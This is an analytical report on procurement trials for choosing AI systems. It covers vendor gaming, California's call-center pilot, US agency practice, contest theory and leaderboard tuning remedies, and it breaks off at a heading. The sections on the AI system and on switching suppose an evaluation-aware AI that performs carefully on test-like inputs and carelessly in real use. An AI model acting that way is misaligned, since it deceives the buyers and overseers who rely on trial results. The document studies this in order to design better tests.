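# Designing competitive trials for choosing among AI systems without rewarding trial gaming

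## What a competitive trial is and how it can be gamed

A competitive trial is a test in which a buyer compares rival systems and adopts one based on the result. Armed forces have chosen aircraft this way for decades, and public agencies and companies now choose AI systems the same way. Because the contract depends on the result, every vendor has a reason to engage in trial gaming, which is anything that raises a system's trial result without raising its value in use.

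A small purchase in California has most of the features that matter in a competitive trial. The California Department of Tax and Fee Administration runs a call center whose agents look up answers for taxpayers in a large collection of guides and manuals. In 2022–23 they answered more than 660,000 calls and 127,000 chat messages, according to the State of California's *Call center productivity project*. The department wanted a tool that would search the manuals and draft replies for agents to check. Two vendors, Ignyte Group and SymSoft Solutions, entered the pilot, according to the State of California's *California signs partnerships to utilize GenAI* (2024). Each was to receive $1 for testing its product over six months in an isolated computing environment, StateScoop reported in *California announces 6-month trial of generative AI tools inside state government*. In May 2025 the department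 announced in *California Moving Forward with Generative Artificial Intelligence in State Call Center* (2025) that it had picked SymSoft for a 12-month contract. The price was up to $444,600, and SymSoft's assistant ran on Anthropic's Claude, according to Bloomberg Tax's *California Tax Department Keeps GenAI Use at Call Center* (2025).

The department's public *Agreement 2023-4207* (2024) sets out the terms of SymSoft's pilot. SymSoft had to reach at least 95% "document result accuracy" and show faster responses than agents managed without AI. It wrote the test plan, ran the tests and reported the results. Up to 50 of the department's staff could then use the assistant for 15 working days, while SymSoft logged their comments and prepared the final report. The department supplied pilot data that SymSoft could use to tune its product, and kept the sole right to accept or reject each piece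 of work. Success in the pilot was one factor in deciding whether SymSoft could bid for the full contract.

The department's gains were modest at first. Government Technology's *In California, an AI Assistant Is Helping Collect Taxes* reports that an initial analysis found the assistant saved about 1.5% of agents' time on calls. The head of the call center called that a major improvement, and the department estimated that it could answer over 10,000 more calls a year. SymSoft set much of the test and scored it while trying to win the contract. That arrangement is fairly common in software purchasing and leaves a good deal of room for gaming, though none of this is evidence that SymSoft gamed the pilot.

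### The buyer, the vendor and the AI system

The buyer cares about latent quality, which is how good a system is for the buyer's purpose. The buyer cannot observe this directly. For the tax department, latent quality means correct, quick answers to every question taxpayers will bring during the contract year, including questions about rules not yet written. A trial can only test a sample of similar questions. Other buyers face the same difficulty. The Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services*, a research plan aimed at low- and middle-income countries, starts from policymakers' worry that they cannot judge the quality of AI products vendors pitch to them.

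The vendor wants to win the contract and profit from it. It also knows things the buyer does not, such as which model it is running, how many versions it tried before the demonstration, what data it used for tuning, and how much it would save by serving something cheaper. The buyer's one advantage is that it knows its own work, and it gives up some of that advantage whenever it shares sample data with the vendor.

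Unlike a company, the AI system on trial has no stake in the contract. It still needs separate treatment because it can behave differently in a test than in ordinary work, even when the vendor has done nothing dishonest. Evaluation awareness is an AI system's ability to tell that it is being tested. In the California case, SymSoft held the contract and built the assistant, while Anthropic developed the model inside it. When the product and the model come from different companies, a model change that the vendor didn't plan can reach the buyer.

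A rough piece of arithmetic separates what the buyer wants from what the buyer sees:

trial result = latent quality + effect of gaming + luck

Suppose one system has a latent quality of 80 and gains 1 point from gaming, while its rival has a latent quality of 76 and gains 7. With equal luck, the worse system wins 83 to 81. If gaming had raised both scores by the same amount, the better system would still have won, so unequal inflation is a greater risk to the buyer than equal inflation. Equal inflation still does harm when the buyer relies on the absolute score, as California did with its 95% floor.

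Most trials that end in a single contract are close to what economists call a tournament, a contest that rewards rank rather than absolute performance. A vendor that wins by one point gets the same contract as one that wins by thirty. Small gains near the top are therefore very valuable, however a vendor achieves them, and each vendor's best choice depends on what its rivals do.

Suppose two vendors have equally good systems, the contract is worth $1m in profit, and tuning a system to the test costs $0.1m (all invented figures). If neither vendor tunes, each wins half the time and can expect $0.5m. If only one tunes, and it then wins 80% of the time, it can expect $0.7m after the cost of tuning, and its rival $0.2m. If both tune, each again wins half the time and can expect $0.4m. Tuning pays better whatever the other vendor does, so both tune. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning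 that neither vendor can gain by changing only its own choice. Both would earn more if neither tuned, but a vendor that stopped alone could expect only $0.2m. Contest theory, the branch of economics that studies such competitions, covers how prizes and rules change the equilibrium.

A buyer that regrets its choice can hold a re-competition, reopening the contract to rivals after adopting a winner. How practical this is depends on the switching cost, which is what the buyer must spend or give up to replace one vendor with another. Under the California agreement, SymSoft had to connect its assistant to the state's security monitoring, fit it to the department's phone software and train the users. A replacement vendor would have to repeat much of that work, and agents would have to unlearn one tool and learn another.

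### Preparation, selection and switching

Preparation gaming is tuning a system to the trial in ways that do not help in use. A vendor might learn that the trial draws its questions from one sales-tax manual and tune its assistant on that manual until it answers those questions almost perfectly, while its answers on fuel and tobacco taxes stay as weak as before. The line between this and honest preparation is not sharp, because the buyer wants vendors to tune on its documents if the gain carries over to the rest of the work. To tell the two apart, the buyer can check whether the system also improves on questions the vendor could not foresee.

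In selection gaming, a vendor enters or privately tests many variants and shows only the luckiest or best suited. Suppose a vendor runs 20 equally good versions of its assistant on the trial's own questions and reports the best score. If luck makes the scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best will on average be about 3.7 points above its true level. A second test on fresh questions would remove most of that gain, because luck does not carry over. Honest engineers also try many versions, but reporting the best of 20 results as though it were the only one is what causes the harm.

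Switching gaming means delivering a system or behavior after adoption that is worse than the one tried. A vendor might win with a large, expensive model and then route most questions to a small one, or cut the time the system spends on each answer, while the buyer still sees the same screen and product name.

The vendor does the preparation gaming and selection gaming, since it controls the tuning and decides which version to enter. Switching gaming can be done by the vendor or by the AI system itself. A system with evaluation awareness could work carefully on inputs that look like a test and carelessly on the rest, without any change to the model or any decision by the company's staff. The two cases need different remedies, because checking that the vendor is still running the same model would catch a substitution but miss a system that behaves differently once the test is over.

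### When a vendor delivers what it showed

Whether a vendor has reason to switch after winning comes down to three quantities. Write *s* for the yearly saving from delivering less than the trial showed, *p* for the chance that the buyer finds out during the year, and *L* for what the vendor then loses, which can include the rest of the contract, repayments, damages and future business. Delivering less brings in *s* for certain and costs *L* with probability *p*, so the expected gain is *s* − *p* × *L*. Delivering what the trial showed brings in nothing extra. A vendor that weighs only expected money therefore keeps its promise when the gain from breaking it is zero or less:

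s ≤ p × L

This is the deterrence condition. Suppose a vendor would save $0.6m a year by serving a cheaper model and would lose $4m if the buyer found out. At a 10% chance of detection, the expected loss is $0.4m, so the vendor degrades the service for an expected gain of $0.2m. At 20%, the expected loss is $0.8m, which exceeds the saving, so the vendor does not degrade the service. The threshold is *s* / *L* = 0.6 / 4 = 15%.

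A buyer can raise either the chance of detection or the loss a caught vendor faces. If the chance of detection is only 5%, the same vendor needs to face a loss of $12m before honesty is more profitable than cheating. Penalties of that size are hard to get from a small contract. California was paying SymSoft about $445,000 for the year, so losing the contract alone would fall far short of the hypothetical $4m, and the rest would have to come from damages or harm to the vendor's standing with other customers. But a small contract also limits how much a vendor can save by cheating on it.

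The condition does not cover a vendor that tuned its system to the test, because that vendor delivers the same system it showed, and an audit comparing the delivered system with the tried one will find no difference. It also does not apply to the AI system itself, which loses no money when a buyer cancels. A penalty can change the system's behavior only by giving the vendor a reason to look for the problem and fix it, and this works only if the vendor can find it. The formula treats *p* as known, but in practice the vendor and the buyer both have to guess it.

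### How US agencies buy and test AI today

The fullest recent account of how public agencies buy AI is *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of the US Congress. Between October 2024 and April 2026, GAO studied the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of the whole federal government. It selected 13 AI purchases across four of the agencies (all but Commerce), read 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed the officials responsible. GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so the findings do not generalize to all federal purchases.

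Officials at all five agencies told GAO they had trouble deciding how to test and evaluate AI, both before and after awarding a contract. Officials from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, said that well-defined universal tests do not yet exist because AI services are so varied and complex. At Veterans Affairs, a team buying a system to help with benefit claims struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor because it lacked technical experts. Several agencies stressed the need to keep testing after adoption because a model's performance can deteriorate.

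The managers of Maven, a Defense Department program that uses AI to pick out potential targets in imagery, gave fairly small contracts to several vendors and tried their products before committing to larger purchases. The federal disaster agency, however, bought a planning tool through an existing contract to meet its deadlines, which left it unable to require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

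To address preparation gaming directly, the White House budget office advised federal agencies in an April 2025 memorandum to evaluate AI on data that the vendor cannot access and that resembles the data of real use as closely as possible. California's agencies do not answer to that office, and the statement of work for the SymSoft pilot did not provide for such hidden questions. GAO did not measure how many federal agencies follow the advice. Its evidence comes mainly from contracts and buyers' accounts of their own difficulties, so it is good evidence that testing is hard but does not show how often vendors game trials. Better records may take time, because none of the four agencies whose purchases GAO examined required staff to collect lessons from those purchases, though all four agreed to start.

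GSA has gone further than most in building a shared place to test. Its USAi platform, launched in August 2025, gives federal staff access to models from several companies and includes an evaluation suite for comparing them before adoption. GSA told GAO's auditors that it runs leading models through the same tests over time, partly to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. Repeated testing also helps guard against gaming by switching models, because models change constantly for legitimate reasons and a buyer who doesn't keep measuring them can't easily tell an upgrade from a quiet downgrade.

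In March 2026 GSA signed an agreement with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to strengthen that testing. GSA says the center will help it choose and interpret benchmarks and carry out hands-on tests in real federal workflows, and that the two will write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes plans for guidelines on assessment before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards. Outsiders cannot yet check these plans against practice. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that GSA did not respond to a reporter's questions about its current evaluation methods, its scoring rubric and any plans to publish results.

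The stakes of those tests have since risen. GSA began charging agencies for USAi in September (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*) and issued contract language for AI purchases in October (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, said that month that the platform was moving from small pilots to operational use, and that GSA would handle acquisition and testing so each agency doesn't have to (FedScoop, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*). Shared testing lets many buyers split the cost of testing well, but it also means a vendor who games one test may gain customers across the government.

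### Four views on how to choose well

A buyer can respond to all this in four main ways. Some would run a good contest, with entry rules and prizes that draw out real quality. Others would make the test harder to prepare for, for example by hiding the questions or drawing them from live work. A third group expects any single trial to mislead and wants competition to continue after adoption, so that the winner can still lose the business. A fourth would audit what the vendor delivers and punish shortfalls, which raises *p* and *L*. These groups disagree largely about four factual questions. The first is how much gaming changes who wins. If it seldom does, a well-run contest may be enough. The second is whether a trial can look the same as real use, to the AI system as well as to the vendor. Hidden questions are worth much less if the system can tell that it is on trial. The third is whether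 buyers can detect a changed system after adoption. If they can't, *p* stays near zero and penalties deter nobody. The fourth is whether buyers can replace the winner at a cost they will accept. If they can't, the winner has no reason to fear a rival and much less reason to fear an audit.

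## The case for choosing by contest

A contest suits a buyer who can recognize a good system but cannot specify in advance what makes it good. California's tax department could write "95% accuracy" into an agreement, but not "useful answers to whatever taxpayers ask next year", because no judge could have decided later whether a vendor had supplied them. Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, starts from the same difficulty in buying research. The buyer cannot observe the researchers' work, and a court cannot verify the value of the results. A contract that pays more for better work therefore fails, because the buyer can always claim that the work was poor and pay less.

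A prize fixed in advance avoids this problem. The buyer owes the same sum whoever wins, so it can't save money by understating the quality of the best entry and may as well choose the one it most wants to use. A court only has to check that the buyer paid. Governments offered such prizes long before economists modeled them. *Prizes and Lemons* (Ding and Wolfstetter, 2009) describes the £20,000 that the British Parliament offered in 1714 for a way to find longitude at sea, and the 12,000 francs that Napoleon offered in 1795 for a way to preserve food, which led to canning. It also reports that astronomers dominated the longitude committee and tried to withhold the money from the clockmaker who had earned it. How hard vendors work for a prize depends on how much they trust the buyer to award it.

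### How a prize produces effort

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, worked out how much effort a contest draws from two equal rivals. They had workers competing for promotion in mind, but the equations fit vendors equally well. Each vendor's trial score is its effort plus luck, with effort measured by the points of real quality it adds. The winner receives *W₁* and the loser *W₂*. Let *G*(*x*) be the probability that the difference between the two vendors' luck is below *x*. A vendor that puts in effort *e* against a rival's effort *r* wins with probability *G*(*e* − *r*), so it chooses *e* to maximize

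*G*(*e* − *r*) × *W₁* + [1 − *G*(*e* − *r*)] × *W₂* − *C*(*e*)

where *C*(*e*) is the cost of effort. At the best choice, a little more effort costs exactly what it brings in. The extra cost is the marginal cost, *C*′(*e*). The extra income is the prize gap times the rise in the chance of winning, and that rise is *g*(*e* − *r*), the density of the luck difference. Equal rivals choose equal effort, so *e* − *r* is zero and the condition becomes

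*C*′(*e*) = (*W₁* − *W₂*) × *g*(0)

How hard the vendors work depends on the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes. A payment that both vendors receive makes them more willing to enter, but it doesn't make them work harder.

Suppose effort *e* costs *e*²/2, so its marginal cost is *e*, and the prize gap is 4. If money is in units of $100,000, winning is worth $400,000 more than losing. Luck in each score follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, so *g*(0) is 1/(2*σ*√π). When *σ* is 2 points, *g*(0) is about 0.141 and each vendor's effort is 4 × 0.141, or about 0.56. When *σ* is 1 point, *g*(0) doubles and effort rises to about 1.13.

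Vendors try harder in the more precise trial because extra effort changes the result only when the two scores would otherwise have been nearly tied. In a noisy trial, luck usually separates the scores by more than a vendor could reasonably make up with extra effort. If two vendors are evenly matched, one that adds 0.1 points of quality raises its chance of winning by 1.4 percentage points in the noisy trial and by 2.8 in the precise one. If the luck comes from which questions are on the test, using four times as many questions would halve the standard deviation and, in this example, double the effort. A buyer can therefore get more effort from vendors by using a longer test as well as by offering a larger contract.

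Lazear and Rosen proved that the right gap between prizes produces the same efficient effort as paying for output directly, as long as contestants care only about expected money. If a point of quality is worth $100,000 to the buyer, efficient effort is 1, and the gap needed to produce it is about $709,000 in the noisy trial and $354,000 in the precise one. Contests are practical because a buyer can often rank two systems without being able to say how good either is. Lazear and Rosen also showed that a fixed standard can motivate as well as a rival does, so a floor like California's 95% could serve the same purpose if the vendor's reward for passing is large enough.

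A trial can be too precise, though. At a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula gives an effort of 2.26, which costs about 2.55, while each vendor can expect only 2 from an even chance at the prize. Either would do better to make no effort. But if one gives up, the other can win with little effort, which gives the first a reason to compete again, so no stable pair of effort levels exists. Lazear and Rosen concluded that contests of this kind work only when chance plays a significant part.

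### How many vendors to admit

Each additional vendor lowers every other vendor's chance of winning, which reduces the expected reward for effort. Taylor concluded that a buyer should limit the number of entrants. Fullerton and McAfee (1999) let the firms' costs differ, proposed auctioning the right to enter, and found that it was often best to admit only two firms.

*Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) gives a simple version of the argument. Each of *N* contestants pays a cost *c* for every new attempt, stops when an attempt is good enough, and wins the prize *W* if its final version is the best. With no limit on attempts, everyone stops at the first attempt that falls in the top *Nc*/*W* of the possible results. If an attempt costs $5,000 and the prize is $100,000, two vendors each hold out for a result in the top 10%, while four settle for the top 20%. In both cases the vendors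 make an average of 20 attempts in total and spend as much as the prize is worth. But the winning result is slightly better with two vendors, lying on average 3.3% from the top of the range, compared with 4% with four.

*Optimal Design of Research Contests* (Che and Gale, 2003) analyzes a contest in which suppliers name their own prizes. The buyer invites two suppliers to develop something, each then states its price, and the buyer chooses the offer whose value most exceeds its price. Che and Gale found this auction optimal in a large class of contests. When one supplier is more efficient, they recommend handicapping that supplier.

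The two-vendor example shows why a handicap can help. If one vendor in the precise trial starts 3 points ahead in quality, near-ties become rare and both vendors' effort drops from 1.13 to about 0.12. Taking 3 points off the leader's score would restore the full effort, but the better system would then win only half the time. The buyer would get an average quality of 2.63, measured from the weaker vendor's starting point, compared with 3.07 without a handicap. A handicap of 1.5 points gives 3.21, better than either, because it restores some of the effort and the better system still wins 86% of the time. Fu and Wu have since shown that the conventional advice to level the playing field does not hold in general. A buyer choosing a system it will use for years should be especially careful with handicaps, because it needs both vendors to try hard and the better system to win.

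The case for a small field also weakens when vendors have little time. Ozdenoren and Erkurt found that if each contestant can make only a few attempts and attempts are cheap, adding a rival makes everyone more selective. This corrects Taylor's derivation, which left out one of the effects of entry. A larger field is then better when results are heavy-tailed, meaning that most attempts are ordinary and a few are far better than the rest, because more vendors bring more independent chances at an exceptional result. This holds only if the best attempt really is better. If a vendor's attempts differ only in their luck on the test, the same search is selection gaming and the buyer gains nothing.

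List, van Soest and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments*, found that effort rises with the number of contestants if very good luck is fairly common, and falls if it is rare. Laboratory and field experiments gave the theory a fair amount of support. Few buyers will know how common very good luck is in their own trial, which is a reason for caution about any fixed number of contestants.

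Variety is another reason to admit more vendors. Buyers and vendors may not know beforehand whether a call center is better served by one large model, several small ones or an improved search engine. Letina and Schmutzler, in *Inducing Variety*, represent the possible approaches as points on a line, with quality falling as an approach gets further from an ideal point that nobody knows. In their basic model, a fixed prize produces no variety because both suppliers choose the middle, where the ideal is most likely to be. They propose a "bonus tournament", in which each supplier may ask for either a low price or a high one after the buyer has seen the results. With prices of $300,000 and $500,000, a supplier can win at the higher price against a rival asking the lower one only if its system is worth at least $200,000 more. This gives suppliers a reason to try different approaches, because that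 is how they can get a large lead. Letina and Schmutzler also show that a buyer may gain from inviting many suppliers, but the gain depends on the suppliers being different. Two AI vendors that build on the same underlying model may add little variety.

None of these designs helps if the best vendor stays away. Ding and Wolfstetter cite John Wesley Hyatt, who invented celluloid while trying to win a $10,000 prize for a substitute for ivory in billiard balls. He patented it instead of entering it because licensing paid better. When a buyer cannot credibly refuse to bargain outside the contest, vendors with outstanding systems may hold them back, leaving the buyer with inferior ones. The prize has to be large enough to make entering worthwhile even for a vendor that knows its system is exceptional.

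### What happens in real contests

The best field evidence on the effect of the number of contestants comes from TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) studied 755 cash-prize contests held between 2005 and 2007, with 2,775 contestants. In each contest, they had 75 minutes to solve three problems, which TopCoder scored automatically for correctness and speed. The company assigned contestants to virtual rooms at random, and the number in a room varied between 15 and 20 for reasons unrelated to their skill. Researchers can therefore separate the effect of more rivals from the effect of better ones.

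Adding rivals barely changed the scores of the weakest contestants, lowered the scores of those in the middle, and raised the scores of the very best. Only about 5% of the observations fall in the range of skill where an extra rival helped. Boudreau and colleagues used a fitted model to simulate increasing each room from 14 contestants to 25 with the same prizes per room. The average score fell by 41 points and the highest rose by 386. Fewer rooms also meant 56% less prize money, and when they put the savings into larger prizes, the average rose by 113 points and the highest by 1,096.

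A buyer adopts one system and cares mostly about the highest score, so these results favor a larger field than the theory of two-firm contests does. But the simulation extends beyond the room sizes in the data, and the data provide no evidence on the choice between two vendors and five. TopCoder's contestants also spent little more than an hour on each contest. An AI vendor may spend months preparing for a trial and will think harder about whether its chances justify the expense.

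Bhattacharya (2018), in *An Empirical Model of R&D Procurement Contests*, studied a program much closer to a technology purchase. Under the Small Business Innovation Research program, the US Department of Defense asks small firms to develop specific products, such as a power system for an amphibious vehicle. In the Navy's version, the Navy pays several firms about $80,000 each for a preliminary study, then gives roughly 40% of them around $1 million each for a further stage. It almost always buys from at most one firm, and many contests lead to no purchase.

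Bhattacharya fitted an economic model to the Navy's research and delivery contracts. He estimated that the department values a successful project at $14–18 million on average and that the firms keep about two-thirds of the surplus. Society would gain from admitting many firms to both stages, but the department would do better with very few, because it captures little of the gain from extra competitors in the later stage. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how firms choose their spending and how they bargain, but they show that the best number of vendors can differ for the buyer and the public.

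The same study estimates that firms do too little research in the later stage because they expect to give up part of its value when they negotiate the final price. Removing that problem would improve social efficiency by 10–14%. A buyer could reduce the problem by agreeing on the price of the full contract before the trial begins.

New York City now uses what it calls challenge-based procurement, in which the city states a problem and leaves the solution to vendors. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Procurement That Turns Pilots Into Programs* (2026) describes the first technology challenge, in which the city asks vendors for ways to modernize the heating and cooling of old public buildings. Evaluators give 30% of the weight to potential emissions cuts, 20% each to the plan for a representative building and to cost-effectiveness, and 15% each to the vendor's capacity and past performance. The city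 may negotiate with up to five proposers.

A winning vendor gets a three-year master contract with an option to extend it. The city first orders a pilot of no more than 12 months and, if that succeeds, orders the full project under the same contract. The vendor must state the price of the full project at the outset. Julia Fusfeld, a city official who works on procurement reform, said that vendors used to spend a couple of years on a pilot and then had to compete again for a longer contract. In Lazear and Rosen's terms, the old system shrank the prize. If a vendor in the noisy trial above thinks there is only an even chance that any contract will follow, the prize gap falls from 4 to 2, and the vendor's effort falls from 0.56 to 0.28.

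The city also relies on independent measurement to decide whether to expand a pilot, whereas SymSoft ran and reported its own tests in California. Heating controls are easier to judge than a chatbot because meters record a building's energy use. But the contract structure would work equally well for an AI assistant, as long as someone other than the vendor can measure how much it helps.

### When gaming also raises the score

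The argument so far assumes that all effort improves the system. The main objection to contests is that a prize also rewards gaming the trial during preparation. The standard treatment of this problem is Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model (1991), in which an employer pays for measured performance but cannot see how a worker divides effort between tasks. Stronger incentives can then lead the worker to shift effort toward whatever raises the measure with the least work.

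If a vendor in the example can also put in gaming effort *m*, its score becomes *e* + *m* + luck. Gaming costs *m*²/2, separately from useful effort. The vendor then sets each kind of effort equal to the prize gap times *g*(0). With a gap of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, it puts in 0.56 of each, which raises its score by 1.13 points but its real quality by only half that. Doubling the prize doubles both kinds of effort. Making the trial more precise also increases both, because it rewards every point more reliably, including points from gaming.

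The buyer still gets some improvement here because gaming doesn't interfere with useful work. It may interfere when the same engineers do both. Suppose the vendor's cost depends on total effort, (*e* + *m*)²/2, and an hour of gaming adds 1.2 times as many points as an hour of useful work. The vendor then spends all its time on gaming. Its score rises by 0.81 points, compared with 0.56 in a contest without gaming, and the buyer gets no improvement.

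| Prize gap | Standard deviation of luck | How gaming works | Useful effort | Gaming effort | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | Not possible | 0.56 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 2 | Separate cost, same effect on score | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| 8 | 2 | Separate cost, same effect on score | 1.13 | 1.13 | 2.26 |
| 4 | 1 | Separate cost, same effect on score | 1.13 | 1.13 | 2.26 |
| 4 | 2 | Shared cost, 1.2 times the effect | 0 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

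Real vendors will seldom switch so completely, because gaming usually has diminishing returns. Vendors use the easiest tricks first, and after a while an hour of honest work adds more to the score than another hour of gaming.

*On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, April 2026) builds on this with a contest model that divides contestants' work into creative effort, which improves a machine-learning model in the way the host wants, and mechanistic effort, which only improves its fit to the contest's particular task. The September revision, retitled *Performance Manipulation* (2026), focuses more on how employers screen job candidates who use AI. In the revised model, creative effort yields more for abler contestants, while mechanistic effort yields the same for everyone and becomes more productive as AI tools improve.

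Qiu and colleagues compare each contestant's choices in the contest with what the same person would do without prizes. Prizes lead weak contestants to increase only their mechanistic effort, which the paper calls performance manipulation, while stronger contestants put in more creative effort. A contest can separate strong contestants from weak ones unless AI tools become so good that mechanistic effort crowds out creative effort for everyone.

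Their advice on prizes seems to contradict the multitask objection. They find that prizes tilted more steeply toward the top reduce the share of contestants who manipulate. Because tuning has diminishing returns, a larger reward pushes a weak contestant to the point where more tuning adds little and creative work becomes worthwhile. But they don't count a contestant who increases both kinds of effort as manipulating, even if much of the higher score comes from mechanistic work. By that definition, no vendor manipulates in the table's separate-cost rows, though half of each rise in score is worthless to the buyer. A larger prize may well lead more vendors to do some useful work, but it won't necessarily make the scores more trustworthy.

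The paper's data come from 28 contests held between 2010 and 2021 on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Qiu and colleagues had a language model label the techniques in about 1,400 contestants' published code as creative or mechanistic. Experts used an average of 1.87 creative techniques and other contestants 0.85, while the averages for mechanistic techniques were much closer, at about 16 and 13. Within the same contest, the two groups did not differ significantly in their number of mechanistic techniques. The labels are rough, since a stronger language model agreed with only 63% of the "creative" ones. Qiu and colleagues also did not test the effect of steeper prizes, so their advice on prizes rests on theory.

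The same data also give some support to choosing by contest. Each creative technique was associated with a final accuracy score about 0.86 percentage points higher, and each mechanistic technique with a score only 0.05 points higher. Kaggle bases the final ranking on test data for which contestants see no results during the contest, and mechanical tuning seems to have done little to raise scores on that data.

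*Position* (2025), a paper that calls AI competitions the gold standard for evaluating generative AI, argues that because some contestants cheat, organizers have had to develop effective measures against leakage, the escape of test material to contestants or into training data. Ordinary benchmarks, which anyone can download and run, often lack such protection. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a book from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that ranking models on held-back data has driven progress in machine learning, despite years of complaints from researchers that competitive benchmarks encourage gaming and narrow goals. The book also describes benchmarks as now being in crisis, so their past success is weaker support for a trial held today.

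Defenders can also point out that a contest can work even when gaming is possible. In the shared-cost example, the vendor abandoned useful work because an hour of gaming added 1.2 times as much to its score as an hour of useful work. If the buyer can lower that ratio to 0.9, the vendor spends all its time improving the system, even with the same prize and number of rivals. Lowering the ratio depends mostly on how the buyer designs the test.

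## The case for making the test harder to prepare for

A buyer worried about gaming can keep the contest and change the test protocol, meaning the rules on what vendors see beforehand, how many systems each may enter, and how the buyer turns answers into a score. The aim is for vendors to gain less from gaming than from honest work.

Most of the recent theory concerns public leaderboards, which rank AI models by their scores on a benchmark, or standard test. Like a trial, a leaderboard gives rewards by rank, though the reward is attention and customers rather than a contract. The main difference is that a leaderboard runs for years, while a buyer may hold a trial only once.

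### Preparing every system equally

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, model a leaderboard as a game in two stages. The tester first announces the rules. The developers then decide, all at the same time, how much to tune their models to the test. Each model has a latent quality *θ*, which the developers know and the tester doesn't. Its score is *v*(*θ*, *e*), where *e* is the total amount of tuning for this particular test. A developer's reward *R* depends only on its rank, and it pays the cost *c* of its own tuning:

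payoff = *R*(rank) − *c*(*e*)

The model rests on three assumptions about scores. First, with equal tuning, a better AI model scores higher. Second, each additional round of tuning helps no more than the one before, and scores eventually level off. Third, the extra tuning a weaker AI model needs to match a better one's score does not shrink as the target score rises. A fourth assumption is that tuning gets no cheaper as a developer does more of it.

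Suppose a contract is worth $1m in profit, and the weaker of two vendors could overtake the better one with $100,000 of tuning. If neither tunes, the weaker vendor spends the $100,000 and wins. The better vendor then tunes just enough to retake the lead, and the two keep overtaking each other until the weaker one would have to spend more than $1m to win. The weaker vendor then does best to stop tuning. The better vendor no longer needs to tune, so it stops too, and the weaker vendor can once again win for $100,000.

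No pair of choices is stable here. More generally, Chen and colleagues prove that there is no Nash equilibrium in which each developer settles on a fixed amount of tuning if some developer can overtake the one directly above it for less than the gap between their rewards. In a trial for a single contract, only first place earns a reward, so stability depends on how much the runner-up would have to spend to overtake the leader.

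If an equilibrium exists, it ranks the models correctly. If a weaker model were ahead of a better one in equilibrium, the weaker model's developer would have to think its place was worth the tuning needed to hold it. By the third assumption, the better model's developer could reach that score with no more extra tuning than its rival would save by dropping back. Taking the place would therefore be worthwhile for the better model's developer, so it would want to change its tuning, and this could not be an equilibrium.

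No developer tunes in such an equilibrium. The one in last place gains nothing from tuning that doesn't move it up, so it stops tuning. The developer above it can then stop without losing its place, and the same reasoning applies to each developer up to the top of the ranking.

Lazear and Rosen found a similar instability when luck played too small a part in a contest, and in this game luck plays no part. A noisy trial can have an equilibrium, as in the earlier example where both vendors tuned and neither could gain by stopping. The harm therefore comes from the money vendors waste on tuning and the risk that the trial ends while the wrong vendor is ahead, rather than from the missing equilibrium itself.

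The proposed remedy is tune-before-test, in which the tester tunes every submitted model on the same data before scoring it. Extra tuning by a developer then adds little to its model's score, so overtaking a rival takes far more of it. If overtaking the model ranked just above always costs a developer at least as much as it brings in, the only equilibrium is for no developer to do extra tuning, and the ranking follows latent quality.

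Chen and colleagues tried this on five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of openly available language models, using model size as a stand-in for latent quality. The test was Winogrande, in which a model must work out what a pronoun refers to. With no shared tuning, 18 extra training steps could change the ranking. After 3,000 shared steps, changing any rank would have taken at least 384,668 extra steps.

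The figure of 384,668 steps is extrapolated from curves fitted to the first 3,000, so it lies more than a hundred times beyond the data. The models also came from one family and presumably started with similar preparation, which is unlikely to be true of rival vendors' models.

That much tuning would not necessarily deter a vendor. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, a study of how to weight test questions, put the price of a fine-tuning example at about $0.0002. Each training step in the Qwen experiment used eight examples, so 384,668 steps would cost roughly $600. A larger model and engineers' time would add to the cost, but a vendor competing for a contract like SymSoft's could easily afford it. The experiment is better evidence that shared tuning very steeply increases the amount of tuning needed to overtake a competitor than that 3,000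 steps would be enough for a commercial trial.

A larger obstacle for most buyers is access. To tune a model in this way, the tester needs its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behavior, or a tuning service that it can trust. California could not have tuned Claude's weights itself, and SymSoft didn't own them either. A buyer has three partial substitutes:

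- It can ask a neutral laboratory to hold and tune the models, if their developers agree.
- It can use the developer's own tuning service, with the same data and settings for every vendor. It then has to trust that the developer runs the service as described.
- It can give all vendors the same large set of examples and the same time to use them.

Giving vendors free examples is the most practical of the three options. A vendor that ignored them would fall behind, so most would use them and have less left to gain from private tuning. But the buyer could not limit how much more tuning each vendor did. Chen and colleagues' experiment doesn't cover any of the three options, or products like SymSoft's that combine a model with a search tool and written instructions.

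Tune-before-test also changes what the trial measures, from how well each system performs as supplied to how well it performs after tuning. This suits a buyer that plans to tune the winner on its own documents. However, a buyer that will use the system as supplied could end up with one that learns quickly from tuning but performs worse without it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may blur this distinction.

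### Hidden and random tasks

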